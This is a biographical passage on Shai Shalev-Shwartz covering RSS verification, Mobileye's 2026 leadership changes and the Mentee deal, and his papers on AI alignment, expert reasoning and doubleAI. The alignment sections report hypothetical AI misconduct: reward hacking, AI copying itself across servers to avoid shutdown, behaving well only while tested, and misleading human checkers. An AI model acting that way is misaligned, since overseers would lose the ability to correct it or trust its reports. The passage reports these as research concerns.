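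Researchers in formal verification complained instead that the original rules and proofs were written in ordinary mathematical prose, not in a formal logic that a computer can check. In 2019 Mohammad Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote RSS rules in such a logic, so that software could monitor whether a car obeys them. In 2022 Ichiro Hasuo and colleagues extended RSS so that a car could be proved to reach a goal, such as stopping on the hard shoulder, as well as avoid a collision. In 2023 Megan Strauss and Stefan Mitsch used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that the following-distance rules prevent collisions. Their proof covers motion along the lane but not lane changes or junctions, where the rules are more complicated.

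According to Mobileye's biography of Shalev-Shwartz, standards bodies around the world have adopted key principles of RSS. The main example is IEEE 2846, published in 2022 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It lists the assumptions that a self-driving car's safety model should make about other road users, including limits on their braking and acceleration. This is close to the thinking behind RSS, but the standard does not require manufacturers to use RSS. It also leaves open the numerical limits, which determine whether a safe gap is 18 metres or 62.

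### Driverless cars in 2026

Driver assistance is still Mobileye's main business, and its driverless service is at an earlier stage. By July 2026, Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA was testing cars that use Mobileye's self-driving system with members of the public in Hamburg, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *创始人跑了！自动驾驶巨头人事巨变* (2026). Mobileye also wants to run robotaxis itself. In June it announced a service planned for 2027 in one American city, according to the financial portal 中财网's *沙舒亚卸任Mobileye CEO 公司推机器人出租车* (2026). It eventually aims for a fleet of 17,000 vehicles, Globes reported in *Mobileye seeks CEO with marketing expertise*.

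Shashua cited permits, public deployments and partners' choice of vehicles as progress when he presented the third-quarter results in late October. But he said "driver-out performance", or how well the cars drive with nobody at the wheel, remained "a critical milestone", according to Globes' *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026). Mobileye evidently still had to show that its robotaxis could operate without a safety driver.

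### Mentee Robotics

Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and the computer scientist Lior Wolf founded Mentee Robotics in 2021 to develop humanoid robots for homes and industry. Mobileye agreed to buy the company for $900 million on 5 January 2026 and completed the purchase on 3 February.

This was a conflict of interest, because two of Mobileye's most senior executives were selling their own company to their employer. Shashua received 37.83 per cent of the price, about $341 million, and Shalev-Shwartz 13.07 per cent, about $118 million, each half in cash and half in Mobileye shares.

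Mobileye's board had set up a committee of four directors with no interest in the deal to evaluate it. The committee met nine times in 2025 and recommended the purchase, which the full board then approved. The audit committee of three independent directors approved it separately under the company's rules for transactions with insiders. Those rules bar directors with an interest in a deal from voting on it, which would apply to Shashua. Shalev-Shwartz is not on the board.

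These are standard safeguards, but the separation was incomplete. Only two of the four directors on the special committee counted as independent under the stock exchange's rules. The chair of the audit committee, Eyal Desheh, also sits on the boards of OrCam and the digital bank One Zero, two other companies Shashua founded. Mobileye discloses these positions and classifies Desheh as independent.

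### A change of chief executive

On 23 July 2026 Mobileye (2026) announced that Shashua would step down as chief executive once it had appointed a successor. He will remain a director, and the board has offered him the post of chairman. He had not yet decided whether to accept it, according to Globes' *Amnon Shashua to step down as Mobileye CEO* (2026). Mobileye released its quarterly results at the same time, and its shares fell by about 15 per cent on the next trading day.

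Shashua said he saw opportunities ahead in advanced AI, autonomous systems and humanoid robotics. Unnamed sources in Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI* (2026) said he was leaving to concentrate on doubleAI, an AI company he founded with Shalev-Shwartz. Mobileye is expected to look for a replacement with experience in marketing and operations, which suggests that the new chief executive will rely on others for technical leadership. As of 29 October it had not named anyone, and Shashua was still chief executive. Mobileye's website lists Shalev-Shwartz as chief technology officer.

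## What has he published about advanced AI and its risks?

In April 2020 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who also wrote the RSS paper, turned to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers want. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* begins with a well-known thought experiment in which a robot earns a reward when a cauldron is full, so it floods the whole workplace to make certain of the reward.

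Most engineers ignored the problem at the time, partly because it seemed to require a superhuman machine. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors thought existing methods were enough to cause it. A company could build a decent product from recorded data, release it, and let it keep improving through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward.

They imagined self-driving cars that are rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving close to the legal speed and giving a smooth ride. One day all the cars stop. When the confused passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off empty at exactly the legal speed, because the designers forgot to reward them for carrying people. Anyone would notice that failure at once. But a chatbot rewarded for making people happy might find that less intelligent people are happier and steer its conversations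 to make people less intelligent, and a generation could pass before anyone noticed.

### Strategic and agnostic misalignment

To define alignment formally, Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors used a verifier, Rₐ, which returns 1 if a sequence of world states s is acceptable and 0 if it is catastrophic. A system's behaviour is "δ-aligned" if

P[Rₐ(s) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ

A reward function is aligned if this condition holds for every policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose reward is within ε of the highest possible. People have only an intuitive idea of Rₐ. If someone could write it as a program, they could solve the problem by subtracting a huge penalty for catastrophes from the reward.

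They thought this definition matched the existing literature but rejected it as too broad. Under it, the reward function of self-driving cars would be misaligned even if the cars worked perfectly, because they could put drivers out of work and cause social unrest. The petrol engine would fail a similar test because of climate change. They therefore separated two kinds of misalignment. In the strategic kind, the learner changes the world during training because the change earns reward. In the agnostic kind, it only fits the world as it is, and harm follows later as a side effect. Their example is Netflix, whose recommendations came from data on viewers and later encouraged binge viewing. They accepted that agnostic harms could be catastrophic but did not regard them as an AI problem.

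In their own definition, a learner is non-strategic if it learns inside a simulator (which they call a buffered environment) and its final policy is δ-aligned there.

They then proved that all learning from a fixed set of data, which covered most of the machine learning in use in 2020, is non-strategic. In the simulated world of such a learner, each state is an example together with its correct answer, and the learner's action is its prediction. The prediction doesn't affect which example comes next, so the verifier, which is shown only the states, is shown the same thing whatever the learner predicts. Data that were acceptable at the start therefore remain acceptable.

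The proof depends mostly on the definition. A verifier without access to the learner's output can't reject it, so a model that learns from text to write convincing fraud letters would also count as non-strategic. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors would call that malicious use. The proof also requires the data to stay fixed. This condition fails if a recommendation system retrains every week on viewers it has already influenced, because its past choices affect the next examples.

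They proved a weaker result for reinforcement learning in a simulator. If a person watches ln(1/ν)/δ randomly chosen runs of the finished policy and finds nothing wrong, the policy is δ-aligned in the simulator with probability at least 1 − ν. About 300 clean runs are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one run in a hundred is catastrophic. Showing the same for one run in a million takes about three million clean runs.

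This result assumes that the person always recognises a catastrophe. The chatbot example shows how that assumption could fail, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected it to hold only in narrow applications. They had no such result for reinforcement learning in the real world, where even test runs could do damage, and they called this kind of learning categorically unsafe.

Reinforcement learning has since become central to language models, and Shashua told Globes in *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026) that the big AI companies now mainly rely on it. The reassuring theorem about fixed data therefore covers only part of how a leading model is trained. The weaker theorem covers the rest only if that training stays inside a simulator and the finished model can't mislead the person who checks it. The second condition is hard to guarantee, because training that rewards a model for satisfying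 a checker can also reward it for misleading one.

### The 2024 warning in *Science*

Four years later Shalev-Shwartz co-authored a much broader warning, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote that AI systems better than people in many critical fields might arrive within the current decade or the next. Spending on training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety.

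The main fear in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which Shalev-Shwartz co-wrote, is that people could lose control of autonomous AI systems. Developers could give a system the wrong goals by accident, because rewards rarely capture everything that people want and training data never cover every situation. Such a system might win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across servers to avoid being switched off. AI systems might gain control without doing any of this, because companies and armies that kept paying people to check AI decisions could lose out to competitors that did not. The worst outcome the paper describes is "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

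They asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to:

- protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents;
- give outside auditors full access to the most advanced models from the start of development;
- make developers prove that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as aircraft makers do;
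- hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented;
- prepare to license exceptionally capable systems, and to halt work on them if they show worrying abilities.

Some of these rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of ability, and would relax if progress slowed. Until the rules were in place, companies should commit to specific safety measures they would take if their AI showed specific dangerous abilities.

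Shalev-Shwartz was one of 25 authors, alongside Stuart Russell, Daniel Kahneman and Yuval Noah Harari. The joint text does not show which parts he wrote or how strongly he held each view. Some of it fits poorly with his 2020 paper, which said that human-level general AI was not coming "any time soon" and set aside misuse and social upheaval as problems of technology in general. Bengio and colleagues treat both as AI risks. They also warn that an advanced system may behave well only while people are testing it, in which case even many clean test runs would prove little. He may have changed his mind in the intervening four years, or accepted wording he would not have chosen himself.

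### Artificial Expert Intelligence

In December 2024 Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues proposed a kind of AI they called Artificial Expert Intelligence (AEI), which would reason as precisely as a top expert in one field. *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (2024) credits Shalev-Shwartz with the concept, the formal analysis and the writing.

The problem they wanted to solve is that small errors add up. If each step of an argument is wrong with probability ε, and one wrong step ruins the result, the chance that all k steps are right is

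(1 − ε)ᵏ ≈ exp(−kε)

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, it gets a 10-step argument right about 90 per cent of the time, a 100-step argument about 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-step argument about once in 23,000 attempts. A model that seems reliable on short problems can therefore be useless on long ones.

Their remedy takes the idea of PAC learning and applies it to each step while the system is solving a problem. The system breaks the problem into sub-problems, proposes a method for each one, and tests the method on randomly sampled cases. For example, it could compare a fast program with a slow but trustworthy one on random inputs. By the standard argument, a method with an error rate above ε passes m independent tests with a probability of at most exp(−mε). If it passes

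m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

tests without a mistake, its error rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. This is the same calculation as for the human checker in 2020, with a computer now doing most of the checking.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and should fail at most 5 per cent of the time. Each step must therefore fail in at most 0.05 per cent of cases. To be 95 per cent confident that every step meets this limit, the system needs each step to pass about 15,200 tests without a failure, or 1.5 million in total. If it tries a thousand candidate methods for each step, it needs nearly twice as many tests, because a bad method is more likely to pass by luck when there are more candidates.

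If no method passes, the system answers "I don't know". This preserves the guarantee, because continuing with an unproven step would bring back the errors the tests are meant to exclude. However, a very cautious system may rarely answer.

The guarantee also requires a reliable way to check each step, on cases like those the system will actually meet, and an "oracle" to confirm that correct answers to the sub-problems add up to a correct answer to the whole. Programming and mathematics often provide reliable checks. For a medical diagnosis or a business decision, both the checks and the oracle can be as hard to obtain as the answer itself.

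### Learning to backtrack

In *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025) assumed that a checker was available and asked how a model could learn to find a correct argument. They illustrated the difficulty with a proof that no whole numbers a, b and c without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c². One might first compare the sizes of the numbers and then look at remainders after division by 2, but neither approach works. Looking at remainders after division by 3 does work. The right-hand side is divisible by 3, while a² + b² leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, because a square leaves 0 or 1 and at least one of a and b is not divisible by 3.

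A textbook would print only the last attempt at a problem, so a model trained on textbooks sees few dead ends and does not learn how to get out of them. To show how badly this can go, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua constructed a puzzle with two parallel roads, only one of which has an exit at the far end. The right choice at the start depends on a parity, the type of function that Shalev-Shwartz's 2017 work had shown neural networks struggle to learn, and everything after that choice is easy. A model that imitates correct solutions has to guess at the start, so it is right half the time. With 20 such puzzles in a row, it solves them all about once in a million attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't help much, because if every attempt in a batch fails, there is no success to reinforce.

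Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's "Diligent Learner" follows one line of reasoning until it finishes or fails. If it fails, it returns to the last correct step, which may be many steps back. Training starts at the end of known solutions. The model first sees everything but the last step and generates several candidates for it. Successful candidates become examples of how to finish, and failed ones become examples of when to backtrack. Each later round removes one more step until none are left, so the model only has to learn one new step at a time.

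The proof makes two assumptions. At every point the model must propose a correct next step with a probability of at least γ, and it must learn to backtrack to the right place. If a solution has fewer than T steps and the model may try each step up to

B = ln(T/δ)/γ

times, rounded up, it succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − 4δ after at most (B − 1)(T − 1) failed branches. For T = 100, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, that is a 96 per cent chance of success with at most 1,782 failed branches. Without backtracking, the chance of 99 correct steps in a row would be about one in 6 × 10²⁹.

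Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call these assumptions mild, but in this example the lemma allows the model to backtrack to the wrong place only about once in 40,000 times. They relax this requirement by showing that the model can often go back too little, as long as it very rarely goes back too far.

The other assumption, that γ stays the same however long the argument gets, can be tested experimentally. In *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) measured γ on puzzles in which a model must reconstruct a logical circuit and each step is harder than the last. In small models, γ fell faster and faster with depth. It held up better in the leading models, but only partly. If γ falls with depth, the number of attempts per step must rise, and the guarantee of an efficient search weakens.

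The two men wrote that their method might be "a concrete step toward the realization of super-intelligent systems". They also wrote that even the best existing models often failed completely once a task passed a certain level of difficulty, and they saw no good reason to expect reinforcement learning to produce backtracking by itself. Within a year, their doubt about reinforcement learning looked too strong. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, wrote that training with extended reasoning had enabled models to propose, criticise and revise their own solutions. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a theoretical case that reinforcement learning with checkable answers is better than imitation for learning to backtrack.

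In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved a series of famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Claude also proved Valiant's hypothesis, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient computation, and wrote a 70-page paper on it. Shashua told Globes that the proof was "dumbfounding" and that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools it used.

These results show that the practical limits were much less firm than the two men had suggested. They do not contradict the theorems, which concern particular training methods on specially built problems. The formula exp(−kε) assumes that mistakes go uncorrected, so it does not apply to a model that checks its work and tries again. In that respect, the results support the two men's emphasis on search and checking. Shashua told the Hebrew edition of Globes that the advance has not yet spread to software, physics and chemistry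 because those fields lack equally certain checks.

### doubleAI

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are trying to build AEI at doubleAI, a company first called AAI. They founded it in late 2023 with Yoav Levine, Or Sharir, Noam Wies and Gal Beniamini, according to Calcalist's *Shashua’s stealth AI startup raises hundreds of millions*. Mobileye's company biography *Amnon Shashua* gives the founding year as 2024.

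In March 2026 doubleAI (2026) announced that it had raised $200 million in a round led by the investment firms Lightspeed and Bessemer, with Nvidia also investing. The round brought its total funding to more than $220 million, at a valuation of $1 billion. But people familiar with Shashua's plans told Globes in August that the company's progress had been slower than planned.

doubleAI's early results are mostly in making software faster, where a computer can measure success. In March the company presented WarpSpeed, a system that rewrites the small programs that run on graphics chips. It made Nvidia's own code 3.6 times as fast, according to Techtime's *doubleAI Claims 3.6x Speedup Over NVIDIA’s GPU Code*. In October the company launched its first commercial product, Maxwell, which rewrites code as it runs to reduce computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *doubleAI’s Maxwell rewrites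 code as it runs to cut compute costs*.

The same month, doubleAI announced a result on the longest path problem, a question about networks that had been open for 38 years. Globes reported that the company had solved it, while the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported only progress, at a cost of $2,000. The problem's name usually refers to finding the longest route through a network that visits no point twice. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that this is extremely hard in general, so the result presumably settles a narrower question.

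doubleAI describes AEI as a way to outperform experts in narrow fields, in contrast to general AI. Yet its mission, in Mobileye's words, is "to crack the code of superintelligence", and the *Science* article that Shalev-Shwartz signed asks governments to prepare to license or halt work on exceptionally capable systems. *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* does not discuss AI risk, so it gives no answer of his to this tension.

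His research arguably addresses part of the danger. Bengio and colleagues worried about systems that produce false but convincing answers, and a system that tests every step and reports when it has no reliable answer should produce fewer of them. But the tests only check whether an answer is correct, so a system could pass them all while solving a problem nobody should have given it, such as how to break into a power grid.
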